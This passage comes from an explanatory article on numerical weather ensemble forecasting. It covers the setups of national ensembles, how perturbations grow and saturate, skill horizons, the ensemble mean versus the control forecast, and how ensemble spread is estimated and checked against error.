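The US system has the oldest design of these. In version 12, introduced on 23 September 2020, NOAA, which includes NCEP, coupled the ensemble's atmosphere to models of ocean waves and airborne particles for the first time (NOAA, 2020). NOAA now also runs 31 members with a machine-learning model and pools them with the 31 physics-based members into a hybrid ensemble of 62 (NOAA, *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*).

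The Canadian figures for number of members and forecast length come from Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Data and Products of the Global Ensemble Prediction System (GEPS)*. The agency's *Chronology of changes to the Global Ensemble Prediction System (GEPS)* records that the grid was 39 kilometres until June 2024. The agency still distributes the output on a coarser half-degree grid. It saves fields every 3 hours to hour 192, then every 6 hours to hour 384.

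The UK Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models* lists a global ensemble with a five-minute time step and 70 vertical levels. An upgrade in January 2026 lengthened its forecasts from 7 to 10 days, according to the Met Office's *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview*. The regional ensemble covers only Britain and its surroundings, so it takes the weather at its edges from the global members.

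### More members or a finer grid

Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of columns. The time step also has to shrink by roughly half, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves cross too much of a grid box in one step. The work per member therefore rises about eightfold, so a centre could run about 400 members at 18 kilometres in the computing time needed for 50 at 9 kilometres.

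Adding members reduces the random error in the mean and the spread, and makes the ensemble more likely to include rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1 per cent, an ensemble of 50 has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one member that shows it, while an ensemble of 400 has a 98 per cent chance. A finer grid improves each member by representing coasts, mountains and the cores of storms more faithfully. If a coarse model cannot produce a certain wind speed, the ensemble will give that speed a probability of zero however many members it has. ECMWF also says a finer grid lets energy pass from small features to larger ones, as it does in the real atmosphere, but warns that the model may develop spurious small features.

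Forecast centres have recently used new computing power to refine the grid rather than add members. In June 2023 ECMWF moved its 50 members from 18 kilometres to 9, the resolution its separate single run already used. Canada went from 39 to 25 kilometres and kept 20 members. Sometimes a centre refines the grid by saving computing time elsewhere. In May 2021 ECMWF switched from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, which saved enough time to increase the number of vertical levels from 91 to 137 without additional computing time.

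For the weeks beyond day 15, ECMWF made the opposite choice, running more members on a coarser grid. Until June 2023, it continued its 15-day ensemble on a coarser grid. Splitting the two systems then let it double the sub-seasonal ensemble from 50 perturbed members to 100. The sub-seasonal grid is four times as coarse as the 15-day grid, so it has a sixteenth as many columns, and its time step is 2.7 times as long. By this estimate, the whole 46-day ensemble needs about a seventh as much computing as one 15-day ensemble. The choice makes sense if fine detail is unpredictable at such lead times, which depends on how perturbations grow.

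### From linear growth to saturation

The possible starting states form a cloud around the analysis. With suitable units, this cloud is a ball. While the perturbations are small, they obey the linear equation for small errors, which stretches the ball in some directions and squeezes it in others. The ball becomes an ellipsoid whose long axis is the fastest-growing pattern. During this stage, which lasts a day or two for the large-scale flow, the spread is proportional to the size of the starting perturbations. If two members start with the same perturbation, added in one and subtracted in the other, they remain mirror images and their average still coincides with the control forecast.

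This symmetry breaks once the members differ enough to amplify errors at different rates. The ellipsoid bends, and ECMWF notes that the distribution then departs from the bell curve. Perturbations that started in unrelated directions now affect one another. For example, a hurricane may turn north in some members and continue west in others. The distribution of its position then has two peaks, and the average of a mirrored pair no longer lies on the control track.

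Errors also travel from small scales to large ones. An error in the position of a thunderstorm grows much faster than one in the position of a depression, but stops growing once the thunderstorms in one member bear no relation to those in another. By then it has disturbed the winds on a somewhat larger scale, where the process continues more slowly. Lorenz analysed this in 1969 with a two-dimensional model of the flow. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, recall the conclusion that in some systems reducing the starting error may not extend the range of prediction at all.

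Whether this happens depends on how the energy of the wind is divided among eddies of different sizes. Suppose that an error confined to eddies of one size takes about one turnover time, the time such an eddy needs to rotate, to spoil the eddies twice as large. If the energy falls off with wavenumber K (the number of waves that fit around the globe) as K^(−5/3), eddies of half the size turn over in about 0.63 of the time. An error that starts at ever smaller scales then needs a total time of

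T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 T

to reach the largest eddies, whose turnover time is T. Each further improvement in the observations buys less than the one before, and the sum never exceeds 2.7 T. If the energy falls off as K⁻³, all eddies take equally long to turn over, every halving buys the same extra time, and there is no limit.

The real atmosphere's energy spectrum follows roughly K⁻³ at the scale of depressions and larger, and K^(−5/3) at smaller scales. More accurate analyses of the large-scale flow should therefore still lengthen forecasts, with diminishing returns once the remaining errors are small in scale. Lorenz estimated a predictability limit of 16.8 days for one of his configurations. His 1969 paper describes a sea gull changing the course of the weather with one flap of its wings, an earlier version of the butterfly example. Durran and Gingrich, cited by Buizza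 and Leutbecher, later found that neither sea gulls nor butterflies matter in practice for present-day forecasts.

Leutbecher and Palmer show the whole course of the growth in one model, using 180 pairs of forecasts from December 2005 to February 2006. They measured how far the two forecasts in each pair, started 12 hours apart, diverged in the height of the 500 hPa surface north of 20°N. At first the differences doubled in about two days. In the pair they map, some regions still agreed after a week, but after two weeks the two forecasts hardly resembled each other. Growth had nearly stopped after about 20 days, when two forecasts for the same moment differed almost as much as two winter states picked at random.

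Meteorologists call this end stage saturation. By then the members have become random draws from the model's climate, so the ensemble spread settles at the climatological standard deviation. The root-mean-square difference between two members settles at √2 times that value.

### A growth law with numbers

The simplest formula that grows exponentially at first and then levels off is the logistic law. Lorenz applied it to ECMWF forecasts in 1982. Let E be the spread at lead time t, E₀ its starting value, E∞ its saturation value and a the growth rate. Then

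dE/dt = aE(1 − E/E∞),

and the solution is

E(t) = E∞ / [1 + (E∞/E₀ − 1) e^(−at)].

While E is small, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and the spread grows like e^(at). As E approaches E∞, the bracket goes to zero and the growth stops.

In an illustrative example, the spread in 500 hPa height starts at 10 metres and saturates at 100 metres. Small perturbations would double in 2.8 days in a quiet weather situation with a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and in 1.5 days in a volatile one with a rate of 0.45 per day. The two-day doubling that Leutbecher and Palmer measured corresponds to a rate of 0.35 per day, halfway between these two rates.

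| Lead time (days) | Spread, quiet (m) | Spread, volatile (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| 5 | 28 | 51 | 23 |
| 8 | 45 | 80 | 35 |
| 10 | 58 | 91 | 33 |
| 15 | 83 | 99 | 16 |
| 20 | 94 | 100 | 6 |

Both ensembles start with the same spread because their initial perturbations are the same size. By day 5 the volatile ensemble has almost twice the spread of the quiet one, and the gap in metres is widest between days 8 and 9. The volatile ensemble's spread then levels off while the quiet one's catches up, and by day 20 both are close to the climatological value. State-dependent error is therefore easiest to see at middle lead times.

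The formula exaggerates the difference in spread at long lead times because it holds each growth rate fixed for three weeks. A quiet spell rarely lasts that long, and members that pass through both quiet and unsettled weather end up with more similar spreads. The formula also ignores that the level at which spread saturates depends on place and season, since weather varies more in winter than in summer and more over the North Atlantic than over the tropics. Those differences come from the climate, not from the state of the atmosphere on the day of the forecast.

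Under this law, a better analysis that cuts the starting spread from 10 metres to 5 delays the spread from reaching 50 metres by 3.0 days in the quiet case but only 1.7 days in the volatile one. Buizza and Leutbecher list estimates of the doubling time that fell from 5 days in a 1966 study to 3 days in 1969, about 2 days in Lorenz's 1982 work and 1.5 days, for northern winter, in Simmons and Hollingsworth's 2002 study. Forecasts nevertheless became useful further ahead. Simmons and Hollingsworth found evidence of skill up to about three weeks ahead after correcting the model's systematic error.

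### Earlier forecasts as extra members

A centre can enlarge an ensemble without extra computing by adding forecasts it has already made, which produces a lagged ensemble. Yesterday's five-day forecast and today's four-day forecast are for the same time, but they differ because they started from different analyses. The Met Office used only lagged forecasts in its monthly experiment of 1985, and its current global ensemble combines the 18 members of the latest run with the 18 from six hours earlier to make 36.

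Older members have had more time to accumulate error. In the volatile case above, members six hours older have a spread about 10 per cent larger at a lead time of one day, 5 per cent larger at day 5 and 1 per cent larger at day 10. Doubling the number of members cuts the random error of the ensemble mean by about 30 per cent, so lagging by a few hours is usually worthwhile after the first day or two. Strictly, though, the pooled members no longer come from one distribution, and weighting them equally counts old information as much as new.

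The Met Office takes the idea furthest in its regional ensemble, which since March 2019 has run three members every hour and pooled those from the latest six hours into an ensemble of 18. This lets the ensemble use the analyses that the UK model already produces every hour (Porson, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *Recent upgrades to the Met Office convective‐scale ensemble*). According to the Met Office's *Improvements to the UK ensemble*, the different starting times provide spread at small scales, and the global members that drive the regional ones provide it at large scales.

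Much longer forecasts can use much longer lags. The Japanese weather service has run five members a day for its six-month forecasts and combined eleven days of starts into a 51-member ensemble (JMA, 2025). It announced an increase to 85 members for January 2026. An extra week and a half of error growth would ruin a five-day forecast, but it matters little for a month's average temperature several months ahead, because errors in the day-to-day weather have already saturated in every member.

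### How far ahead the forecasts have skill

An ensemble still has something to offer as long as its distribution is a better forecast than the climatological distribution. Buizza and Leutbecher turned this into a measurement and called the result the forecast skill horizon. They compared the two distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than x, y is the value that occurred, and H is 0 for negative arguments and 1 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. The horizon is the lead time at which the ensemble's average score stops being significantly lower than that of climatology, at the 99 per cent level.

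They used 107 ECMWF forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each with 51 members and 32 days long. For the climatological forecast they took 100 sequences of real weather from the same season in the previous 20 years. They repeated the comparison after smoothing the fields in space and averaging them over time, and found these horizons, in days:

| Variable and region | Single moment, detail down to 170 km | Single moment, detail down to 3,000 km | 8-day average, detail down to 170 km |
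|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, north of 20°N | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 500 hPa height, south of 20°S | 19 | 21 | 21.5 |
| 850 hPa temperature, north of 20°N | 23 | over 32 | over 28 |
| 850 hPa temperature, south of 20°S | 16.5 | 23 | 25 |
| 850 hPa temperature, tropics | 22 | 26.5 | over 28 |
| 850 hPa west–east wind, north of 20°N | 17 | 27.5 | 23 |
| 850 hPa west–east wind, south of 20°S | 15.5 | 19.5 | 20 |

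(The 850 hPa level is about 1.5 kilometres up. "Over" means that skill had not run out by the last lead time they could check.)

Averaging over several days removes the passing depressions, whose timing nobody can predict three weeks ahead, and leaves slower shifts in the flow. Over all the variables and regions Buizza and Leutbecher studied, each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by about half a day. Part of this gain could be an artefact, since an average centred on day 20 also includes earlier days that are easier to predict. When they checked, the forecasts of averages still had significantly more skill than the daily forecasts had on average.

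The horizon is defined by a significance test, so it gets longer when more forecasts are tested, because a smaller advantage over climatology becomes detectable. For northern 500 hPa height, the horizon was 18.5 days with 28 forecasts spread over the year and 21 or 22 days with all 107. A 21-day horizon means that the forecast for day 20 beats climatology by a detectable margin, but most of the skill is gone well before then.

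Buizza and Leutbecher obtained these figures after subtracting the model's average error, which they estimated from reruns of past dates, because model drift can lower the measured skill of the forecasts. Without this correction, the horizon for tropical temperature at 850 hPa drops from 22 days to 12.5, and the horizon for its 8-day average drops from over 28 days to 6.5. Outside the tropics, the correction typically adds about three days for forecasts of single moments.

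The theoretical limit may lie further out. In 2008, Kleeman used ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members from a coarse model, which he assumed was perfect, and estimated that a forecast for the middle latitudes merges with climatology only after about 45 days. He prescribed the sea surface temperatures, which excludes any signal that originates in the ocean. Errors grow more slowly in the ocean, sea ice and land surface than in the air, and conditions there can shift the odds of the weather for months after individual days have become unpredictable.

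## What the ensemble mean estimates

Write μ for the mean of the forecast distribution that the members sample, V for its variance, and T for the weather that occurs. If a forecaster issues a single number f, its expected squared error is

E(f − T)² = (f − μ)² + V.

V is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster uses everything known at the start, so no choice of f can reduce it. The other term is zero only when f equals μ. The ensemble mean m estimates μ, the single number with the smallest expected squared error, which is not necessarily the most useful forecast.

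### One member against the mean of many

Suppose the members and the truth are independent draws from the same distribution with mean μ, so that no statistic could be used to distinguish the truth from the members. Meteorologists then call them exchangeable. The truth and each member both have an average squared distance of V from μ, so a member has an expected squared error of V + V = 2V. The ensemble mean of N members has an average squared distance of V/N from μ, so its expected squared error is V + V/N = V(1 + 1/N).

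| Members averaged, N | Expected squared error | Root-mean-square error, as a share of one member's | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2V | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.125V | 75% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 1.05V | 72% | 95% |
| 50 | 1.02V | 71% | 98% |

(The possible gain is the fall from 2V to V that an infinitely large ensemble would bring.)

If V is 4 square degrees, a single member is typically wrong by 2.8 degrees and the mean of 50 members by 2.0. A centre would have to estimate V from the scatter of the members. Leith (1974) derived the formula for the error of the mean and wrote that as few as eight members would appreciably improve the operational forecasts of the day. Going from 8 members to 50 lowers the root-mean-square error of the mean by only 5 per cent. Larger ensembles are useful mainly because they give better estimates of the spread and of the probabilities of rare events.

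Du, Mullen and Sanders (1997), in *Short-Range Ensemble Forecasting of Quantitative Precipitation*, tested the formula on forecasts of rain from a storm that deepened explosively over the United States in December 1987. They ran 25 members for 36 hours on an 80-kilometre grid and checked the rain in each six-hour period against some 1,800 gauges. Eight to ten members gave about 90 per cent of the improvement that 25 members gave, much as Leith's formula predicts. But the improvement was usually smaller than predicted. The root-mean-square error of the 25-member mean should have been 72 per cent of a single member's. It was close to that at 12 and 18 hours, but typically 85 per cent or more at other times.

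One storm is a small test, but errors shared by all the members would explain the shortfall. By hour 18 every member had produced too much total rain, and by hour 30 the average member had produced about three times the observed amount. If every member has the same error b in addition to its own, the expected squared error is 2V + b² for a member and V(1 + 1/N) + b² for the mean, so averaging does not reduce b². With b² equal to 1.5V, the root-mean-square error of a 25-member mean is 85 per cent of a single member's.

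More runs of the same model cannot reduce b, but forecasts from different centres may share fewer errors. Toth, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The Virtues of Ensemble Forecasting*, cite a comparison in which six single forecasts from different centres gave a better mean than 50 ECMWF members. They leave open whether the improvement came from using different models or different analyses.

### How far the control lies from the mean

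If the control forecast, c, replaces f in the first formula, its expected squared error is (c − μ)² + V. Its average error in the present weather situation is c − μ, which the ensemble estimates as c − m. If the control forecast for a town is 14 degrees and the ensemble has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, then by this estimate the control is on average 2 degrees too warm in such a situation. Its root-mean-square error is √(4 + 4), or about 2.8 degrees, compared with about 2 for the ensemble mean.

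The difference c − m stays close to zero until the perturbations stop growing linearly. In Ehrendorfer's one-variable example, where the truth ends near either +1 or −1, the control ends near +1 and exceeds the mean of the distribution by 0.32. The control's error on any one occasion is almost always about 0 or about 2, and it averages 0.32 over many such occasions.

A small difference may be chance. With 50 members and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the mean typically misses μ by 0.28 degrees.

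The difference between the control and the ensemble mean can also leave out a large error. If the model is a degree too warm in this kind of weather, so are the control and every other member, and the error cancels in the subtraction. The same happens when a biased instrument distorts the analysis and therefore all the starting states. So a control that agrees with the ensemble mean may still be badly wrong.

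### Why averaging reduces the error

Suppose all the members have a trough over the Atlantic on day 5, but the showers are in different places in each. In the average, the trough keeps most of its depth, while the showers blur into a wide area of weak rain. For any part of the forecast on which the members disagree completely, the average of 50 members has only 2 per cent of the variance of a single member.

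Unpredictable detail adds to a single forecast's squared error twice, because the forecast has showers where none fall and lacks the showers that do fall. Averaging the ensemble smooths out the misplaced showers, leaving only the second error. Leith attributed much of the improvement in his calculations to this damping of erroneous small-scale structure. In one case, wind forecasts improved most 6 to 10 days ahead. In another, which roughly matched the resolution of the operational models of the time, they improved considerably from day 2 to day 5.

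As the members come to disagree about larger features, the ensemble mean loses the showers first, then the individual depressions, and finally the broad waves in the westerly winds, leaving roughly the climatological average. A finite ensemble's mean still varies randomly around that average, with a standard deviation about 14 per cent of the climatological one for 50 members. The expected squared error of the mean therefore levels off near the climatological variance, which is the variance of the quantity over many dates without any forecast information. The control's squared error levels off at twice that variance, as does the squared difference between two members. The mean's root-mean-square error therefore starts equal to the control's and ends up 29 per cent lower.

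Toth and colleagues estimated how this advantage builds up, using a simple error-growth law and 14 members of the US ensemble. Almost all of it came from the cancelling of unpredictable detail. With 20 or more members, the calculated advantage neared 29 per cent beyond day 15, but having more than about ten made no difference until around day 13. Perturbations that happen to resemble the analysis error also bring the mean closer to the truth, but this effect contributed 8 per cent at most. Toth and colleagues did not tune the law to the ensemble, so these figures are rough.

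How soon the ensemble mean becomes more skilful than a good single forecast depends on the variable. In 2005, when ECMWF still ran its main single forecast on a finer grid than its ensemble, the single forecast beat the ensemble mean for 500 hPa height during the first few days. For rainfall, whose detail is partly unpredictable even at short range, Palmer and colleagues report that the mean was virtually as skilful as the single forecast from the start and more skilful later.

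### What averaging removes

Suppose that half the members of an ensemble forecast no rain for Thursday and the other half forecast 20 millimetres. This can happen when a small shift north or south determines whether a band of rain reaches a town. The mean and standard deviation are both 10 millimetres, but no member forecasts close to 10 millimetres.

The mean is still the best forecast by squared error. A forecast of 10 millimetres has a squared error of 100 whichever half of the members is right, whereas a forecast of 0 or 20 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 400 the other half, which averages 200. But the mean is not enough for a user who has to act on a threshold. If more than 15 millimetres would flood a cellar, half the members predict a flood, so the estimated risk is 50 per cent, but a forecast of 10 millimetres suggests that the cellar will stay dry. Adding the standard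 deviation does not fix this. A bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 10 gives a 31 per cent chance of more than 15 millimetres, a 38 per cent chance of 5 to 15, where there are no members, and a 16 per cent chance of less than zero.

Averaging also flattens real rainfall forecasts over an area. In the 1987 storm, it enlarged the areas of light rain and shrank those of heavy rain. Du and colleagues scored how well the forecast and observed rain areas overlapped, with an allowance for overlap by chance. For amounts of at least 0.25 or 2.5 millimetres in six hours, the mean scored better than the average member through the first day. For at least 13 millimetres in six hours or 25 in twelve, it never did. Whether averaging improved the forecasts therefore depended on the amount of rain. Averaging weakens extremes of any kind in this way. If four members each have a depression 40 hPa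 deep, in four places too far apart to overlap, the mean has four depressions only 10 hPa deep.

The mean of a set of possible weather maps is generally not a possible weather map, and its fields may also violate the relations that hold between variables in real air. If half the members have a westerly gale of 20 metres per second and half have an easterly gale of the same speed, the average wind is calm. Saturated air has a vapour pressure of about 6.1 hPa at 0 °C and 23.4 hPa at 20 °C. Averaging two members with these values gives 14.7 hPa at 10 °C, a relative humidity of 120 per cent. In the real atmosphere, clouds would form before the humidity got that high.

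### Whether the control is more useful than the ensemble

Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024) took the criticism much further in *Ensemble forecasting: A foray of dynamics into the realm of statistics*, arguing that the lower error of the ensemble mean hides a loss of predictive content, and that any rational user can benefit more from the control forecast than from the whole ensemble.

The data were 180 forecasts of 500 hPa height between 30°N and 65°N, started twice a day from December 2017 to February 2018. The US ensemble then had 20 perturbed members, and its control ran on the same grid. The main evaluation used the US analysis as the truth. A second evaluation, called the perfect ensemble, used a randomly chosen member as the truth and the other 19 as the ensemble, so flaws in the model or the perturbation method could not explain the results.

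At the start and for the first few days, the members had about twice the control's error variance. On average over the 180 cases, even the best of the 20 members was worse than the control until day 3.5, or until day 5 in the perfect ensemble. So the real atmosphere does not run through the middle of the members the way it does in textbook drawings.

A perturbed forecast rarely beats the control over half a hemisphere, because two weather maps of that size can differ in many independent ways. A random perturbation is almost certain to point in a direction unrelated to the control's error, so it adds its own error without cancelling any of the control's. Palmer and colleagues calculated in 2006 how often a member of a perfect ensemble should beat the control at short range. The chance is 35 per cent for one variable at one place, 28 per cent in two dimensions, 7 per cent in ten, and about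 one in a million in a hundred. Feng and colleagues found that random draws in 33 dimensions best reproduced the errors of their perfect ensemble. With that many dimensions, Palmer's formula gives a chance of about one in 280.

Palmer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from this. A member that is less accurate than the control over the whole hemisphere may well be more accurate over southern England, and another may be more accurate over Spain. A centre can also easily make individual members more accurate by shrinking the perturbations. But when ECMWF did this in 29 forecasts from spring 2005, its probability forecasts for temperature became worse because the members stayed too close to the control.

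Feng and colleagues count an ensemble as bracketing the truth only if some member lies at least as far from the control as the truth does, measured in the direction of the truth. In 33 dimensions the truth is typically 5.7 standard deviations from the control, while a member's displacement in any single direction has a standard deviation of 1. Even an ensemble of 200 would meet this condition less than once in a million cases, although their simulation drew the truth from the same distribution as the members. An ensemble can therefore fail the test without being faulty, simply because a few dozen points cannot fill a space of 33 dimensions. Most users want a forecast of one variable at one place, and there the range of a reliable 20-member ensemble contains the truth in 19 cases out of 21.

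#### Information and Noise

The claim about predictive content rests on a new measure. Take the map of differences between the forecast and the climatological average, and do the same for the truth. Split the forecast map into a part that is proportional to the true map and a part at right angles to it. Feng and colleagues call the squared size of the first part Information and that of the second Noise, each divided by the squared size of the true map. The error variance, on the same scale, is then

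error = Noise + (1 − √Information)²,

and the squared correlation between the two maps is

r² = Information / (Information + Noise).

The ensemble mean had less Information than the control, a loss equivalent to about 18 hours of lead time. Feng and colleagues equate this with about eight years of progress in weather forecasting. The mean also had far less Noise, so its error was lower. In their view, users can always reduce Noise statistically but cannot restore lost Information. They cite a result by Roman Krzysztofowicz that a forecast that better distinguishes between future situations is worth more to every user who can calibrate it.

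The argument fails when the forecasts are calibrated. The simplest calibration multiplies the forecast differences from climatology by a constant. Doubling them quadruples Information, although the user learns nothing new from the doubled map and the correlation does not change. Feng and colleagues themselves note that Information and r² are interchangeable only for forecasts with the same variance, and the mean has much less variance than the control because it is smoother. The following made-up but mutually consistent figures, for a lead time of about a week, show how much the scaling matters.

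| Forecast | Information | Noise | Error variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble mean × 1.29 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The control has more Information than the mean until the forecaster multiplies the mean by 1.29 to give it the same variance as the control. The control then has much less. By the standard of calibrated forecasts, the two should be compared by correlation. In the study, the mean lost a moderate amount of Information and a large amount of Noise, which normally means a higher correlation. The control may be ahead during the second day, when the mean has already lost some Information but hardly any Noise.

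#### Correcting the control instead

Feng and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computing than running an ensemble. They smooth the control forecast statistically and attach to it the errors of similar past forecasts. Smoothing can recover part of the ensemble mean's advantage over the control. Toth and colleagues showed an older comparison in which both the control and the ensemble mean were smoothed by the amount that gave each the highest correlation at each lead time. The ensemble mean kept some advantage, though the sample was small.

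What a user can learn from the control's final value is also limited in principle. In the one-variable example, suppose the best estimate of the starting state is 0.1 on half of all days and 0.5 on the others, always with a standard deviation of 0.1. The control ends near +1 every time. Past records show that the truth ended near −1 on 8 per cent of days, so the corrected control gives a probability of 8 per cent every day. An ensemble gives 16 per cent when the estimate is 0.1 and practically zero when it is 0.5. A user who can spend 1 to avoid a loss of 10 if the state ends near −1 should act whenever the probability exceeds 10 per cent. This user never acts with the corrected control and loses 0.8 a day on average, but with the ensemble acts on half the days, at an average cost of 0.5 a day.

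So it cannot be true in principle that the control is better for every rational user. A statistician could match the ensemble in this example by using the control's starting value as well as its final one, but in a weather model the starting value is about a billion numbers. The example assumes that the ensemble gets the difference between the two kinds of day right. Feng and colleagues doubt that the day-to-day changes in real ensembles are of much use, and only verification can settle that.

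Palmer and colleagues reported a test of real forecasts using a betting game on the temperature at Heathrow airport. An imaginary casino set its odds from a bell curve centred on ECMWF's higher-resolution single forecast, with a width taken from that forecast's past errors. The gambler spread the stake according to statistically adjusted ensemble probabilities and reinvested everything. Betting seven days ahead, the gambler turned £1 into more than £10³⁰ over 2003, an average gain of about 21 per cent a day. The gambler won at every lead time, by the largest margin at six to seven days. When the casino set its odds from the ensemble instead, a gambler who combined the ensemble with the single forecast still made money at lead times up to about four days, so the single forecast contained useful information that the ensemble lacked.

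These results come from one station and one year. The casino also did not shift its bell curve towards climatology at long lead times, as a good correction of the control would, so some of the winnings may have come from smoothing alone. Feng and colleagues attribute similar results elsewhere to this effect, through the lower Noise of the ensemble's median. In the game, however, the control with a fixed allowance for error, which is the simplest version of their alternative, gave a much worse forecast than the ensemble at day 7.

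The choice of forecast depends as much on what the user needs as on the measure of error. The control is the better choice for someone who needs a single realistic map for tomorrow, with sharp fronts and full-strength winds, because it is closer to the truth over a large area than almost any perturbed member. The ensemble mean is better for someone who wants the smallest squared error a week ahead. The owner of the cellar can instead count the members with more than 15 millimetres of rain.

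No published reply to the 2024 paper seems to have appeared by December 2026, and forecasting centres have not changed their practice because of it. *A Review on Development, Challenges, and Future Perspectives of Ensemble Forecast* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Feng co-authored, still describes ensembles as an integral part of operational forecasting. In 2017, Toth, Feng and others had more moderately suggested running ensembles for the intermediate lead times, where averaging filters most effectively, and considering statistical alternatives for the shortest and the longest.

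## Computing the spread and checking it against average error

A forecaster can check an ensemble mean of 15 degrees against the next day's temperature, but cannot check the spread this way, because the weather happens only once and a single temperature does not show the width of the distribution it came from. Leutbecher notes in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* that nobody knows this distribution any better after the event than before it. Forecasting centres therefore collect many forecasts and compare the members' average variance with the average squared error of the ensemble mean. For a reliable ensemble the two should agree, but only after corrections for the number of members, for bias and for errors in the verifying data. Any of these corrections can be as large as the faults the centres are looking for.

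### Two divisors for the variance

Suppose the five members of an ensemble forecast 11, 13, 14, 16 and 21 °C for one place and time. The mean is 15 °C, the members deviate from it by −4, −2, −1, 1 and 6, and the squared deviations add up to 58. Dividing by the number of members, N = 5, gives a variance of 11.6 and a spread of 3.4 degrees. Dividing by N − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 14.5 and a spread of 3.8 degrees. Meteorologists use both divisors.

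Let μ and V again be the mean and variance of the distribution that the members sample. For any set of members x₁, …, x_N with average m,

Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − N(m − μ)².

Each of the N squares in the sum on the right averages V, and (m − μ)² averages V/N, so the left side averages NV − V = (N − 1)V. Dividing it by N − 1 therefore gives V on average, while dividing by N gives slightly less because m is computed from the members and so lies closer to them than μ does.

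If truth and members are exchangeable, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is V(N + 1)/N. Hence

expected squared error = (N + 1)/N × average variance with divisor N − 1,

expected squared error = (N + 1)/(N − 1) × average variance with divisor N.

In the example, 6/5 × 14.5 and 6/4 × 11.6 both give 17.4, so the estimated typical error of the mean is the square root, 4.2 degrees. For the town where the five members forecast 8 to 12 degrees for Thursday, the spread was 1.4 degrees with the divisor N. The expected squared error there is 6/4 × 2 = 3, so 1.7 degrees is a more accurate estimate of the typical error.

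Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, write the relation with the divisor N − 1, while Roberts and Leutbecher (2025), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, use N. Either is correct with its own factor. Using the wrong factor, or none, makes small ensembles look worse than they are:

| Members, N | Error ÷ spread, divisor N − 1 | Error ÷ spread, divisor N | Sampling error of one spread |
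|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.095 | 1.225 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 1.106 | 24% |
| 20 | 1.025 | 1.051 | 16% |
| 50 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.010 | 7% |

(The two middle columns give the root-mean-square error of the mean of a perfectly reliable ensemble, divided by its spread.)

Leutbecher considers the factors negligible for most purposes with 50 members but necessary with 20 or fewer. They affect Buizza and colleagues' comparison of ten-member ensembles from ECMWF, Canada and NCEP. All three had too much spread early in the forecast and too little later, but ECMWF's shortfall towards day 10 is fairly small once the factor for ten members is included.

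### Averaging the variances before taking the root

To check the spread over a whole season, a centre has to average the daily variances and take the square root, because averaging the spreads themselves gives too small a value when the spread varies. Suppose that the spread is 1 degree on half the days and 3 degrees on the other half, and that the ensemble is reliable and large enough to ignore the factor above. The variance and the squared error both average 1 on the first group of days and 9 on the second, or 5 over all days, so the combined spread and the root-mean-square error are both 2.24 degrees. The average of the two spreads is only 2 degrees, and a centre that used it would wrongly conclude that its ensemble was 11 per cent too narrow.

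The reason is an identity:

average variance = (average spread)² + variance of the spread.

Here it reads 5 = 4 + 1. Averaging the spreads first drops the last term, which makes the result too small, especially for ensembles whose spread varies most from day to day. Fortin and colleagues, who in 2014 published one of the proofs that spread and error match under exchangeability, recommended averaging the variances and taking the square root last. Chance variations in the spread have the same effect as real ones. Even if the true standard deviation never changes, the spreads of five-member samples from a bell curve, computed with the divisor N − 1, average 6 per cent below it.

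The rule also holds for averages over regions. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that ECMWF's day-5 forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground had a root-mean-square error of 2.74 degrees in the US Midwest and 4.74 degrees in Siberia in 2025. With the two regions weighted equally, averaging the squared errors and taking the square root gives a combined error of 3.87 degrees, whereas averaging the two figures directly gives 3.74.

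### How much of the spread is chance

The last column of the first table shows how far the spread of a single forecast is typically off because the ensemble is finite. For a bell-shaped distribution, the sample variance with divisor N − 1 has a relative standard error of √(2/(N − 1)). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the spread has a relative standard error of about

1/√(2(N − 1)).

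If the true standard deviation is 3 degrees, the spread of a 10-member ensemble is typically off by 0.7 degrees, and that of a 50-member ensemble by 0.3. Two 50-member ensembles drawn from that distribution would typically differ in spread by 0.4 degrees. A forecaster who sees the spread rise from 3.0 to 3.3 degrees therefore has little reason to think the weather has become less predictable. This noise also weakens the apparent link between spread and error in small ensembles.

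The spread is harder to estimate for rainfall, because a few very wet members can dominate the variance. If the forecast distribution is exponential, with many small amounts and a long tail of large ones, the spread of a 50-member ensemble has a sampling error of about 20 per cent, twice the value for a bell curve.

Averaged over many forecasts, the chance errors in the spread largely cancel. The measured error of the mean is then less certain than the spread, because each forecast has N members but only one outcome. With bell-shaped errors and J independent forecasts, the root-mean-square error has a relative sampling error of about 1/√(2J). For 90 forecasts, one winter at one place, that is 7 per cent, so a spread that is 5 per cent too small would be hard to detect. Averaging over a hemisphere helps, though by less than the number of grid points would suggest, because neighbouring points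 share the same weather. Successive days do too, and Leutbecher allows for this by randomly resampling the dates many times, in blocks of consecutive days long enough to preserve the correlation, and measuring how much the difference between spread and error varies.

### Correcting for bias

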